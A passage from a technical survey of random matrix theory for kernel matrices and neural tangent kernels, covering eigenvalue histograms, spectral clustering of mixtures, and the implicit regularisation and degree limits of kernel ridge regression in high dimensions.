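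### The tangent kernel

The NTK of a deep network has one term for each layer of weights. The term for the output weights is the conjugate kernel of the last layer. The term for the weights into layer l is the entrywise product of K_(l−1) and a matrix of inner products of backpropagated derivatives, where K_0 is the Gram matrix.

The entrywise product removes most of the sampling noise. Off the diagonal, the entries of the derivative matrix are close to b^(2(L−l+1)), with errors of order 1/√N. The entries of K_(l−1) there are of order 1/√n, so each product is off by about 1/n. The error matrix therefore has bounded Frobenius norm, which is too small to affect the eigenvalue histogram. On the diagonal, the entries of the derivative matrix are close to a^(L−l+1), where a = E[σ'(ξ)²]. The difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal values adds a multiple of the identity.

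The resulting lemma of Fan and Wang states that the NTK has the same limiting histogram as

K_L + b²K_(L−1) + b⁴K_(L−2) + ... + b^(2L)K_0 + r·I,

r = (a − b²) + (a² − b⁴) + ... + (a^L − b^(2L)).

Sampling noise therefore enters only through the conjugate kernels. The histograms of these kernels don't determine the histogram of their sum, because the kernels are correlated and share some eigenvector structure. Fan and Wang derive a longer recursion that follows all the layers jointly and solve it numerically within seconds on a laptop.

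In the simulated five-layer network, a is about 1.11, so r is about 2.6 and the bulk of the NTK stays above that value. The theory and the simulation agree here too. (On CIFAR-10 images, the approximation for the NTK turned out to be more sensitive to a few dominant directions in the data than the one for the conjugate kernel.)

Wang and Zhu show that, for one hidden layer, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK stays above a positive constant if n and p are proportional, the data points are nearly orthogonal, and N grows faster than log n. For centred and rescaled ReLU, their lower bound is about 0.27. The smallest eigenvalue of the conjugate kernel, however, is zero whenever N < n. This is because the conjugate kernel corresponds to training only the N output weights, while the NTK corresponds to training all N(p + 1) weights in both layers, which exceeds n even for a fairly narrow network.

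### Very wide networks

When N/n tends to infinity, the conjugate kernel converges to M, and Wang and Zhu describe the remaining error. They rescale it to √(N/n)·(K − M). By Gaussian equivalence, K behaves like M^(1/2)(ZZ'/N)M^(1/2), where Z has independent normal entries. For N much larger than n, ZZ'/N is close to I + √(n/N)·W, where the histogram of W is a semicircle from −2 to 2. The rescaled error therefore behaves like

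M^(1/2)·W·M^(1/2).

The limiting histogram of the rescaled error is what Wang and Zhu call a deformed semicircle law. If b = 0, M is close to the identity and the law is an ordinary semicircle. The table of bulks fits this: at N = 100n, the eigenvalues for the centred absolute value run from 0.81 to 1.21, close to 1 ± 2·√(1/100). If b is not zero, the error is largest along the directions in which M is large. The rescaled error of the NTK has the same limiting histogram because the first-layer weights contribute much less, of order √(log n/N).

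Wang and Zhu simulated a cosine-type activation with n = 1,900, p = 2,000 and N = 200,000, and a rescaled arctangent with n = p = 1,000 and N = 100,000. Their theorem holds for fixed data under nearly the same orthogonality condition as Fan and Wang's. They also show that in this regime, ridge regression on the random features has asymptotically the same training error as regression with the infinite-width kernel. For linear target functions, the test errors also match asymptotically.

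### As many data points as weights

The lower edge of the NTK cannot stay above zero for every sample size, because the rank of the NTK is at most the number of weights. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer in the regime where n is proportional to Np and N is proportional to p. For example, when p = N = 100 and n = 10,000, the network has 10,100 weights. The conjugate kernel then has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so it does not affect the histogram, which depends only on the first-layer weights.

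(The introduction to the paper describes the NTK in the proportional regime as a shifted conjugate kernel. By Fan and Wang's lemma, this is true only if b = 0. Otherwise a multiple of the Gram matrix remains.)

The gradient for coordinate k of weight vector j is proportional to σ'(w_j·x)·x_k, so the NTK is a Gram matrix in Np dimensions. Benigni and Paquette write

σ'(ξ) = E[σ'(ξ)] + αξ + ψ(ξ),

where ψ is uncorrelated with constants and with ξ, and has variance β². The constant part spans only p dimensions and produces a small group of outliers. The remainder ψ acts like independent noise and adds β² to the variance in every direction. The term αξ gives the features α(w_j·x)·x_k, which are quadratic in the data, and this part has a structure that does not appear in the conjugate kernel.

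Suppose that N ≤ p and all the output weights are +1 or −1. In suitable coordinates, the quadratic features are √λ_j·x_j·x_k, where λ_1, ..., λ_N are the eigenvalues of the N-by-N matrix of inner products of the weight vectors. If j and k are both at most N, the two features √λ_j·x_j·x_k and √λ_k·x_k·x_j are multiples of the same product. Together they have variance λ_j + λ_k in one direction and zero in the other. If k is larger than N, there is only one feature, with variance λ_j. So a fraction N/(2p) of the Np directions have variance equal to the sum of two eigenvalues, an equal fraction have zero variance, and the rest have variance equal to a single eigenvalue. Multiplying these variances by α² and adding β² gives the covariance spectrum of all the gradient features. The limiting histogram of the NTK is the Marchenko-Pastur map of this spectrum with ratio n/(Np).

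The zero directions matter when β = 0, as for σ(x) = x²/2. With p = N = 100, the network has 10,100 weights, but there are only 5,050 distinct products of two coordinates. In the linear approximation, it can therefore fit at most 5,050 of the 10,000 labels exactly. Any nonlinearity in σ' makes β positive and removes this limit.

The theorem holds for data with independent coordinates and for random bounded output weights, but the limit is less explicit for most choices. It requires σ' to be continuous, so it does not cover ReLU.

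### Individual eigenvalues and eigenvectors

The theorem Fan and colleagues proved in February 2026 also applies to the random features σ(w_j·X_i) on fixed data when n and N are proportional.

For a centred activation, the theorem implies that, with high probability, no eigenvalue of K lies a fixed distance outside the predicted bulk. It also implies that each eigenvalue inside a regular part of the bulk is within about n^(−1+ε) of its predicted position, for any small ε > 0, which is almost as fine as the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvectors are spread out, with no coordinate much larger than 1/√n.

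Fan and colleagues also approximate v'(K − zI)^(−1)v for every fixed unit vector v, almost down to the scale of single eigenvalues. The approximation depends only on the mean and covariance of s, and they call it a strong form of Gaussian equivalence. They use the exact infinite-width kernel matrix M as the covariance because El Karoui's linear approximation to M is too coarse at this scale.

For regression on random features, the equivalence can fail once the sample size n is of order p². The quadratic part of the activation then contains structure that independent noise lacks, as in the polynomial regime for kernel matrices.

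### When a few directions dominate

So far the data points have been nearly orthogonal. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) studies normal data where the j-th eigenvalue of Σ is of order j^(−α), with α > 1. Such decay is common in image and language data. For α = 1.31, which the paper uses in its experiments, trace(Σ) is less than four times the largest eigenvalue, however large p is. The inner products of different points are then comparable to their squared lengths, so El Karoui's approximation does not apply.

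They average over the data instead of the neurons and study the N-by-N covariance matrix of the features, which corresponds to infinitely many data points and a finite width. For a polynomial activation of degree k, the j-th eigenvalue of this matrix is of order

(log^(k−1)(j + 1)/j)^α

for almost all j up to N, with high probability. A random layer thus preserves the exponent α and changes the decay only by logarithms. The theorem requires p to be at least N, or slightly more than N^(1/k) if k ≥ 2. A nonlinear layer can therefore have more neurons than the data have dimensions and still continue the power law, because products of coordinates supply the extra directions.

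The logarithm comes from counting these products. A product of k different coordinates has variance of order (j_1·j_2·...·j_k)^(−α), where the j's are the coordinates' positions when ordered by variance. About x·log^(k−1)(x) combinations of positions have a product of at most x. Sorting the variances in decreasing order then gives the formula. These products form the identity term in El Karoui's setting, but here their variances decay along with the linear part, so the eigenvalues don't level off at a positive constant.

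The logarithmic factors visibly affect the decay at practical sizes. For α = 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted straight lines on a log-log scale to eigenvalues 11 to 200 for x², x³ and x³ − 3x in the infinite-width limit. The slopes were between −1.06 and −1.17, flatter than the true exponent of −1.31. Simulations with ReLU and with neurons that output 0 or 1 also show the expected decay for the largest eigenvalues, though the theorem does not cover these activations. For a fixed covariance, the distribution of the data hardly matters for ReLU but can matter for x³. When the coordinates are +1 or −1 before scaling, the largest eigenvalue for x³ is 0.30 times its value for normally distributed data, although the rate of decay is similar.

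## Does the approximation hold for structured and real data?

El Karoui's approximation requires points that have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, and many datasets do not have this geometry. El Karoui raised the problem himself in 2010. Although his models allow any bounded covariance and many kinds of dependence between coordinates, they all produce this geometry, which he called "relatively poor". High-dimensional normal data with a bounded covariance has the same geometry, so he also warned against assuming normality.

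### Two histograms to plot first

El Karoui suggests plotting two histograms before relying on the theory, one of the scaled squared lengths |X_i|²/p and one of the scaled inner products X_i'X_j/p of different points. The squared lengths should cluster around a single value and the inner products around zero. If they do not, he expects random matrix results to be of little help.

The second check can fail harmlessly when all points share a mean vector m. If |m|² = 0.3p, for example, the inner products cluster around 0.3. One can expand f around 0.3 instead of 0, and the coefficient of the Gram matrix becomes f'(0.3). A wide spread of inner products is more serious, because no single tangent line fits f at all of them.

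Small datasets hurt the approximation less than badly shaped ones do. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* reports that the 2010 theory was accurate in limited simulations with only several tens of dimensions and about five times as many points.

### Points of different lengths

Elliptical data have the form X_i = r_iΣ^(1/2)Y_i, where r_i is a random number independent of Y_i. Multiplying by r_i changes a point's length but not its direction, so the lengths vary while the inner products still concentrate around zero.

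For an inner-product kernel and bounded r_i, the off-diagonal entries are still nearly linear. The diagonal entries, however, are now close to f(r_i²τ), which differs between points. The identity term therefore becomes a diagonal matrix with entries

f(r_i²τ) − f(0) − f'(0)r_i²τ.

If f(t) = e^t, τ = 1, and r_i² is 0.5 for half the points and 1.5 for the rest, the diagonal terms are 0.15 and 1.98, instead of 0.718 for every point. The nonlinearity then affects the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and it gives more weight to the points with larger r_i².

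Distance kernels change even more. Their off-diagonal entries are close to f((r_i² + r_j²)τ), which takes the values f(1), f(2) and f(3) in this example. For f(t) = 1/(1 + t), these values form a matrix of rank two, so two eigenvalues grow like n, and the kernel matrix is a nonlinear function of the lengths. The Gaussian kernel e^(−t/2) is an exception, because e^(−(r_i² + r_j²)/2) splits into one factor for each point, so the matrix has rank one.

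### A low-dimensional signal in high-dimensional noise

El Karoui's second 2010 paper considers data that lie near a low-dimensional structure, such as a curve or a sphere in three dimensions. In the notation used here, each point is

X_i = √p·Y_i + Z_i,

where Y_i is the signal and Z_i is noise with covariance Σ and average variance τ. The signal and the noise have comparable lengths. The signal's eigenvalues are of order n, so the paper divides the kernel matrix by n.

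The scaled inner product of two points is

X_i'X_j/p = Y_i'Y_j + (Y_i'Z_j + Y_j'Z_i)/√p + Z_i'Z_j/p.

If the signals have length 1, Σ = I and p = 1,000, the terms that contain noise have a combined standard deviation of about 0.055. For a kernel function with slope at most 1, replacing f(X_i'X_j/p) by f(Y_i'Y_j) changes a typical entry of the divided matrix by at most about 0.055/n. The Frobenius norm of the error is therefore at most about 0.055, and this crude bound is enough even when n is much larger than p.

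To first order, the noise has no effect on an inner-product kernel. The large eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are those of the signal's kernel matrix, to which Koltchinskii and Giné's fixed-dimension theory applies. Kernel PCA is then nonlinear. If the signals lie on a circle, for example, kernel PCA with the kernel t² again recovers the sine and cosine of twice the angle, even though each point has 1,000 noisy coordinates.

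Noise changes a distance kernel because it adds about 2τ to every scaled squared distance between different points. The kernel f(t) therefore acts on the signal like f(t + 2τ). With τ = 1, for example, 1/(1 + t) becomes 1/(3 + t). For a signal on a circle of radius 1, the entries range from 0.2 to 1 without noise and from 0.14 to 0.33 with it. In general, the shifted kernel also has different eigenvectors.

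For the Gaussian kernel, the shift only multiplies the entries by a constant:

e^(−(t + 2τ)/2) = e^(−τ)·e^(−t/2).

The leading eigenvectors are therefore the same as without noise, and for τ = 1 the leading eigenvalues shrink to 37 percent of their noise-free size. El Karoui sees this as a theoretical reason to prefer the Gaussian kernel for such data. Some methods divide each matrix entry by the square roots of its row and column sums, which also cancels the constant factor.

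This advantage depends on all the noise vectors having nearly the same length. If the noise is R_iZ_i, with R_i varying between points, the (i, j) entry of the Gaussian kernel matrix gains the factors e^(−τR_i²/2) and e^(−τR_j²/2), which change the eigenvectors. Inner-product kernels preserve the signal's kernel if the R_i are not too large.

### Classes that are barely separable

The signal can also be much weaker. In *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data*, Couillet and Benaych-Georges (2015) let n and p grow in proportion and draw the points from a fixed number of normal distributions, one for each class. The class means differ by order one, although a typical point has length √p, and the traces of the class covariances differ by order √p. With differences this small, the share of misclassified points generally does not vanish, and differences that are too small do not appear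 in the leading eigenvectors.

For example, two equally large classes might have means μ and −μ, where |μ| = 2, with identity covariance and n = p = 1,000. The scaled squared distance between two points is then about 2 within a class and 2.016 across classes, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in both cases. A pair from different classes is closer than a pair from the same class about 45 percent of the time. The usual justification for spectral clustering, that chains of short distances connect the points of a class, therefore does not apply here. Couillet and Benaych-Georges conclude that the kernel need not decrease with distance.

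They study the normalised Laplacian, whose entries are n·K_ij/√(d_i·d_j), where K_ij = f(|X_i − X_j|²/p) and d_i is the sum of row i of K. Its largest eigenvalue is n, and the entries of the corresponding eigenvector are proportional to √d_i. They show that, after subtracting this eigenvector's component, the matrix is close in operator norm to the sum of a multiple of the noise's centred Gram matrix, a multiple of the identity, and a low-rank matrix that contains the class differences.

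The kernel affects the class differences only through f, f' and f'' at 2τ, where the scaled squared distances concentrate. The table gives the coefficient of each kind of difference, with two examples for τ = 1. Covariances differ in shape if, for instance, their large variances lie in different directions.

| Difference between classes | Coefficient, at 2τ | e^(−t/2) | 1 + (t − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
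| Means | −2f'/f | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance shapes | 2f''/f | 0.5 | 4 |
| Covariance traces | f''/f − (f'/f)² | 0 | 2 |

(The printed theorem has a factor of 5/4 in front of the squared term in the last row, but expanding the row sums gives 1. The Gaussian kernel confirms this: differences in length multiply its entries by one factor for each point, and after the normalisation these factors appear only in the top eigenvector.)

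Suppose first that the classes differ only in their means, as in the example. For identity covariance and two classes of equal size, an outlier eigenvalue appears if |μ|² exceeds 1/√c, which is 1 when n = p. With |μ| = 2 and the Gaussian kernel, the outlier lies at 6.97, while the bulk ends at 4.72. If the fluctuations of its eigenvector are normal, splitting the points by the sign of their entries misclassifies about 4 percent of them, compared with 2.3 percent when μ is known. Every kernel with f'(2τ) ≠ 0, including f(t) = t, has the same asymptotic accuracy, so choosing a nonlinear f does not improve it.

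Now suppose the two classes have equal means but covariances of different shapes. In the first class, half the coordinates have variance 1.5 and the others 0.5, and in the second class the two halves are swapped. For a decreasing convex kernel and n = p, the theorem gives an outlier above the bulk only if −f''/f' exceeds 8 at 2τ. For e^(−t/2) this ratio is 0.5. More data within the proportional regime would not produce an outlier for this kernel, because the required ratio never falls below 4.

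The kernel 1 + (t − 2)² does much better. Its slope is zero at 2τ = 2, so the Gram matrix and its noise disappear. For n = p, almost all eigenvalues approach 4, and the class difference produces an outlier at 5. The outlier's eigenvector aligns perfectly with the classes in the limit, so it can correctly classify all but a vanishing share of the points. Couillet and Benaych-Georges mention a follow-up study in which kernels of this type could still find classes whose shapes differ much less, where the Gaussian kernel necessarily fails.

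But the same matrix has a larger outlier at 9, whose eigenvector shows only which points have above-average norm. Analysts who keep only the largest eigenvalues could therefore miss the classes. Couillet and Benaych-Georges found a similar case in a simulation with three classes, where an uninformative eigenvector ranked between two informative ones.

If only the traces differ, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue n already separates the classes, because the row sums depend on the points' lengths. For example, with p = 1,000 and variances of 1 and 1.13, a cut-off on length misclassifies about 9 percent of the points. At most one other informative outlier eigenvalue can appear, however many classes there are, and its eigenvector often adds little.

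Couillet and Benaych-Georges compared the theory with 192 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, using the Gaussian kernel. They centred the images and rescaled them by a common factor. Although the images are far from normally distributed, the predicted mean and spread of each class in the leading eigenvectors visually matched the data. However, the three digits are easy to tell apart, so the comparison does not test the theory near the detection threshold.

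### Which activations reveal which differences

Liao and Couillet studied one random layer on Gaussian mixtures in 2018. The Hermite coefficients from the earlier sections show what such a layer can detect. Differences in means enter through the Gram matrix, which has weight a_1². Differences in covariance enter through the squared inner products and the lengths, and both of these terms are proportional to a_2². This sorts the common activations into three groups:

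- The identity, sign, step function, erf and sine have a_2 = 0 and reveal differences in means only.
- The absolute value and the cosine have a_1 = 0 and reveal differences in covariance only.
- ReLU and leaky ReLU have both coefficients and can reveal both.

A nonzero coefficient does not guarantee an outlier. For the two covariances with swapped halves and n = p, the kernel matrix of an infinitely wide layer of absolute-value neurons has almost all its eigenvalues near 0.363 and an outlier near 0.44 that reflects the class difference. For ReLU neurons, a_2² is only 0.08 and the Gram matrix makes the bulk much wider, so the class difference does not produce an outlier.

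Finite width makes detection even harder. The sampling noise of N neurons spreads out the eigenvalues near 0.363, and by the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, the outlier should emerge only when N exceeds about 21n.

### Clusters of different sizes

In many datasets, some clusters are much tighter than others. Suppose that two tight clusters have variance 0.01 per coordinate and centres a squared distance of 0.04p apart, while a third cluster has variance 1 per coordinate. The squared distance divided by p, written t, is then about 0.02 within a tight cluster, 0.06 between the tight clusters and 2 within the wide one. A Gaussian kernel e^(−t/h) with h = 2 gives similarities of 0.99 within a tight cluster and 0.97 between the two, so it hardly distinguishes them. With h = 0.02, these similarities become 0.37 and 0.05, but two points in the wide cluster have a similarity of e^(−100), which is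 too small to group them together.

*Multi-kernel spectral clustering* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. It sets the bandwidths to chosen quantiles of the observed squared distances, which requires no labels or prior knowledge of the scales. When the distances for each pair of clusters concentrate, the kernel matrix is close to a matrix that has a single value for each pair of clusters and whose leading eigenvectors are constant on each cluster.

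Averaging can also add information. In one of their examples, two clusters have the same centre and covariances I and 2I, so the scaled squared distances concentrate around 2, 3 and 4. A single Gaussian kernel then has block values u², u³ and u⁴ for some number u, which form a matrix of rank one. Averaging two kernels with different bandwidths gives a matrix of rank two, so a second eigenvector also separates the clusters.

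Lin and colleagues bound an eigenvector's error at each data point. Operator-norm bounds control only the total error, which could be concentrated on a few points. They know of no earlier per-point bounds for high-dimensional kernel matrices, even with one bandwidth. They prove that K-means clustering on the leading eigenvectors classifies every point correctly with high probability if the clusters and the relevant eigenvalues are sufficiently well separated. This setting is much easier than that of Couillet and Benaych-Georges, where some errors are usually unavoidable.

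### Photographs in a random network

Fan and Wang tested their theorems for deep networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used n = 5,000 images with p = 3,072 pixel values each and a random network with five layers of 10,000 neurons. They rescaled all images to the same length, so the data pass El Karoui's first check by construction.

The second check is harder to pass. For images scaled to length 1, the inner products typically range from −0.5 to 0.5, compared with −0.02 to 0.02 for independent normal data of the same dimension p. The range for independent data shrinks like 1/√p, so independent noise would need to have only about five dimensions to produce inner products as large as those of the images. Removing the ten leading principal components preserves most of the visible detail in the images and narrows the range to −0.2 to 0.2, which corresponds to about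 30 dimensions.

After this removal, the predicted eigenvalue histograms of both the conjugate kernel and the NTK closely match the simulated ones. Without it, the prediction still fits the conjugate kernel well, but the NTK deviates from its prediction.

The entrywise products in the NTK are a likely explanation. Adding a low-rank matrix uu' to a kernel matrix K moves only a few eigenvalues, but taking their entrywise product multiplies each entry K_ij by u_i·u_j. The result usually has the same rank as K, so it can change the whole eigenvalue histogram.

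The fit after removal is good, and better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes that the largest inner product is small compared with n^(−1/4), about 0.12 here, but typical values reach 0.2.

But the test is less demanding than it may seem. The prediction starts from the actual eigenvalue histogram of the images, so the test checks how the network transforms that histogram, not whether the images resemble noise. The activation also appears to be the rescaled arctangent from the paper's synthetic test, which is nearly linear and has no quadratic term because it is odd. At an inner product of 0.5, its infinite-width kernel differs from the linear approximation by less than 0.01. At the same inner product, the kernel for centred and rescaled ReLU is 0.43, while its linear approximation is 0.37.

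We also can't infer much about the largest eigenvalues from a matching histogram. Fan and Wang ran a second experiment on 10,000 images of airplanes and cars, with five principal components removed from the data. The network had four layers of 1,000 neurons and a sigmoid activation. Before training, the histogram of the conjugate kernel's eigenvalues again agreed closely with the theory, but the largest eigenvalue was about 500, while the average was about 1.

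## What can a kernel method learn in this regime?

When n and p grow in proportion, kernel ridge regression with a smooth inner-product kernel makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression on the raw coordinates. The nonlinear part of the kernel acts only as an additional ridge penalty.

### The implicit penalty

With a penalty γ, kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new point x as

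k(x)'(M + γI)^(−1) y,

where k(x) is the vector with entries f(X_i'x/p). Suppose first that f(0) = 0, and ignore the small remaining constant term. El Karoui's theorem then replaces M with f'(0)·XX'/p + υI. The new point is nearly orthogonal to every training point, so k(x) is close to f'(0)·Xx/p. There is no υ in this vector, because υ comes from the inner product of a point with itself. Substituting both approximations and dividing by f'(0) gives

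(Xx/p)'(XX'/p + δI)^(−1) y, with δ = (γ + υ)/f'(0).

This is linear ridge regression on the features x/√p with penalty δ. If f(0) is positive, the constant term adds an intercept. The eigenvalue of that term is of order n, so the penalty hardly shrinks the intercept.

Even with γ = 0, a penalty of υ/f'(0) remains. The table gives its value for points of squared length p.

| Kernel | f'(0) | υ | Implicit penalty |
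|---|---|---|---|
| e^t | 1 | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| (1 + t)² | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU layer, infinite width | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.363 |
| ReLU tangent kernel, one hidden layer | 0.5 | 0.341 | 0.682 |
| erf layer, infinite width | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0.095 |
| Ten centred ReLU layers, infinite width | 0.045 | 0.955 | 21 |

Training both layers of a wide ReLU network thus nearly doubles the implicit penalty. With ten layers, the penalty is so large that when n = p, the linear part of the fit keeps at most 16 percent of the labels' component along any eigenvector of the Gram matrix.

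The theorem about M does not by itself justify this substitution. Applied to n + 1 points, with x as the last one, it shows that the error in k(x) has vanishing length. But the weight vector (M + γI)^(−1)y has length of order √n, so even a short error vector could change the prediction. The substitution does have a small effect on average over new points. Apart from the constant part, k(x) for a random x has a component of only order 1/√p along any fixed direction, and so do the errors. For light-tailed data, the mean squared change in the prediction is then only of order 1/p.

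### How large the error is

The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix now determine how well the method predicts. Let the target function have a linear part of variance v_1 and a nonlinear part of variance v_2, and let the label noise have variance s². For points on the sphere or with coordinates ±1, a formula of Misiakiewicz gives the mean squared difference between prediction and target at new points:

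error = v_1·B + (v_2 + s²)·V + v_2,

B = 1 − c + c·average of δ²/(λ + δ)²,

V = c·average of λ/(λ + δ)².

The averages are over the eigenvalues λ of the Gram matrix. B is the share of the linear part that the method fails to learn, and V is the share of the noise that enters its predictions. The nonlinear part of the target appears twice because the method cannot learn it and because it acts like additional noise in the training labels.

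For the exponential kernel with n = p and γ = 0, B is 0.39 and V is 0.24. If the linear and nonlinear parts each have variance 1 and the labels have no noise, the error is 0.39 + 0.24 + 1 = 1.63. Always predicting the mean would give 2, and the best linear function would give 1.

The error is smallest when δ = (v_2 + s²)/v_1. If the noise and the nonlinear part together have less than 0.718 times the variance of the linear part, the exponential kernel penalises too much even with γ = 0. The best non-negative γ is then zero, and the method should fit its training labels exactly.

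### Fitting noise without harm

The identity term makes exact fitting fairly safe even when labels are noisy. With γ = 0, let a = M^(−1)y, so the prediction at x is the sum of a_i·f(X_i'x/p). The function f is the sum of its tangent line at 0 and a remainder. The tangent lines add up to the linear ridge fit. At the training point X_i, the remainder adds υa_i, which equals the residual of that fit. Misiakiewicz describes these two parts of the solution as a regular component that predicts and a "spiky" one that interpolates.

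The spikes extend far from the training points. For the exponential kernel, the remainder is e^t − 1 − t, which is 0.718 at the training point and still half as large at an angle of 42 degrees. But in 1,000 dimensions, a new point is typically within ten degrees of perpendicular to every training point, where the remainder is almost zero. When the labels are pure noise of variance 1 and n = p, the linear part leaves a training error of 0.39, which the spikes remove. The predictions at new points have a mean square of 0.24. With the linear kernel and no penalty, this mean square would grow without bound as n and p increase together.

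High dimension is essential here. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) studies the fixed-dimensional case, where the interpolating method's error does not vanish as data accumulate.

*Just Interpolate* uses the mechanism to bound the error at new points. It keeps El Karoui's data model and the proportional regime, but requires slightly more than eight moments instead of four. The function f must be nonlinear and smooth near 0, and the noise variance and the diagonal values of the kernel must be bounded. The target must belong to the kernel's function space, and the bound depends on its norm there, which is the length of the shortest weight vector that represents the target in the kernel's features.

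The bound has a variance part and a bias part. For Σ = I and f(0) = 0, the variance part is essentially 8s²V, eight times the exact value. The bias part is the squared norm of the target times a quantity that is small only if the eigenvalues of M decay quickly. (The printed approximation to k(x) omits the constant f(0), but restoring it adds only a term of order 1/n to the variance.)

A larger implicit penalty lowers the variance but raises the bias. *Just Interpolate* illustrates this with the kernel e^(2t), p = 100, n = 500 and three covariance matrices. As the eigenvalues decay more slowly, the implicit penalty rises from 0.005 to 0.25 to 0.75. The variance bound falls from 14.3 to 0.45 to 0.19, while the bias bound rises from 0.08 to 0.75 to 1.62 (all up to constant factors). In simulations with p = 200, an intermediate rate of decay gave the lowest test error.

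The paper also includes a test of a Gaussian kernel on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with about 10,000 images per pair and 784 pixels per image. Of the penalties 0, 0.1 and 1, zero gave the lowest test error for every pair. This fits the rule for the best δ, since digit labels contain little noise, but the agreement is only qualitative because the images are far from isotropic.

According to the paper, the error of interpolation does not vanish for isotropic normal data. This is consistent with the formula for V, by which a fixed share of the noise remains in the predictions at fixed n/p.

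The assumption about the norm is restrictive because even a single coordinate, x_1, has a norm that grows with p, as *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) shows. For the exponential kernel, the squared norm of x_1 is exactly p, because the feature proportional to x_1 is x_1/√p. More generally, for Σ = I, the variance of a function is at most about f'(0)/p times its squared norm, so a target whose norm stays bounded as p grows is almost constant on such data. The bound is therefore not very informative for isotropic data, but it can be useful when a few directions have most of the variance.

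### A limit on the degree

With more data, a kernel method can learn more than the linear part. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies points distributed uniformly on the sphere. It shows that if n lies between p^ℓ and p^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, kernel ridge regression learns only the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to the target.

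The lower bound applies to every method that predicts with a weighted sum of the functions f(X_i'x/p), whatever its loss function and even if the weights are chosen with knowledge of the target. Such a method can at best project the target onto the span of these n functions. Since the points have no preferred direction, this projection captures, on average over datasets, the same share of every spherical harmonic of degree k. The shares over all harmonics of all degrees add up to at most n, and there are N_k independent harmonics of degree k, so the share for each of these is at most n/N_k.

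For n = p = 1,000, such a method can capture at most 0.2 percent of the variance of a quadratic harmonic. For p = 100 and n = 10,000, the limit for cubic harmonics is 5.8 percent, while quadratic harmonics are within reach because N_2 is only 5,049.

Kernel ridge regression attains the degree-ℓ limit if the kernel gives enough weight to every degree up to ℓ. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU layer without biases does not meet this condition because it has no cubic part. Ghorbani and colleagues show that when the condition holds, every sufficiently small positive penalty gives the optimal error. A method that almost interpolates noisy labels is therefore asymptotically as good as any other.

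The number of points needed grows quickly with the degree. Suppose the target is the sign of x_1 and p = 100. The linear part accounts for 64 percent of the variance and the cubic part for another 11 percent. Since there is no quadratic part, the error stays near 36 percent until n approaches N_3 = 171,600. It then falls to about 26 percent, and improves again only when there are enough points for degree 5. By contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues note that gradient descent on a single neuron can learn a target of the form σ(w·x) from about p·log p points, under technical conditions on σ. This is possible because gradient descent can rotate the neuron's weight vector towards w, whereas a fixed inner-product kernel has no preferred direction.

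Donhauser and colleagues extend the limit to data with independent coordinates and any covariance matrix Σ. They replace p by the effective dimension D, the trace of Σ divided by its largest eigenvalue. Their proof again uses the vector k(x). If n is of order D^q, the inner products between x and the training points are at most about D^(−1/2), so their powers above ⌊2q⌋ are smaller than 1/n. A sum of n such terms with bounded weights vanishes in the limit, which leaves a polynomial.

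For points projected onto a sphere, this polynomial has degree at most ⌊2q⌋. For unprojected points, the bound is 2⌊2q⌋, because the kernel can also depend on the squared length of x, which is quadratic in x. Both bounds are weaker than the degree ⌊q⌋ that Ghorbani and colleagues obtain. For q = 1, they allow degrees up to 2 and 4, respectively, whereas El Karoui's theorem leads to degree 1. Kaushik and colleagues lower the bound to ⌊4q/3⌋ for normal data with any covariance matrix, when the target depends on only a few projections of the data.

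The limit applies to Gaussian and Laplace kernels and to the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any fixed depth. Changing the bandwidth does not seem to remove it. If the bandwidth is too small, the prediction is close to zero almost everywhere. Donhauser and colleagues prove that, for a class of kernels that includes the Laplace kernel, the same bound holds as the bandwidth tends to infinity.

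They suggest using prior knowledge instead, for example by selecting features or by choosing convolutional kernels for images. In one experiment, they predicted house prices from 372 observations with up to 107 features. As they added features greedily, the test error of the Laplace kernel fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to a tightening limit on what the kernel can represent rather than to noise, because ridge regression and interpolation had the same error.

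### Why the error can rise with more data

Between the powers of p, the error follows a staircase, with one step down for each degree that the method learns. Near a step, it can also go up. Misiakiewicz computes the error when n is proportional to N_ℓ, the number of harmonics of degree ℓ. By then the method has learned all lower degrees, and the formulas for B and V apply again. The ratio n/N_ℓ replaces c, the variance of the degree-ℓ part replaces v_1, and v_2 becomes the variance of all higher degrees. With w_k for the weight of degree k in the kernel, the penalty is now

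δ_ℓ = (γ + w_(ℓ+1) + w_(ℓ+2) + ...)/w_ℓ.

The rise comes from V, which peaks near n = N_ℓ, where the Marchenko-Pastur law for degree ℓ extends down to zero. The directions with eigenvalues near zero contain almost no signal, and only δ_ℓ prevents the method from amplifying the noise along them. As n grows further, these eigenvalues move away from zero and the error falls again. For p = 100, peaks can occur near n = 100, 5,049 and 171,600.

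Whether a peak is visible depends on δ_ℓ and the signal-to-noise ratio. The table uses ℓ = 1 and γ = 0, with a linear target and noise that each have variance 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| n/p | e^t | erf layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The erf layer does worse with n = p than with n = p/4. The exponential kernel has no peak here because its implicit penalty is large enough to prevent one. That penalty falls from 0.718 at degree ℓ = 1 to 0.437 at ℓ = 2 and 0.310 at ℓ = 3, so the kernel's later peaks can be more pronounced.

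Peaks can occur even with noiseless labels, because the part of the target above degree ℓ acts as noise. For ℓ ≥ 2, the theorem covers targets whose coefficients of degree ℓ and higher are random. A result for every fixed target would need finer control of the eigenvectors.

### Data with a few strong directions

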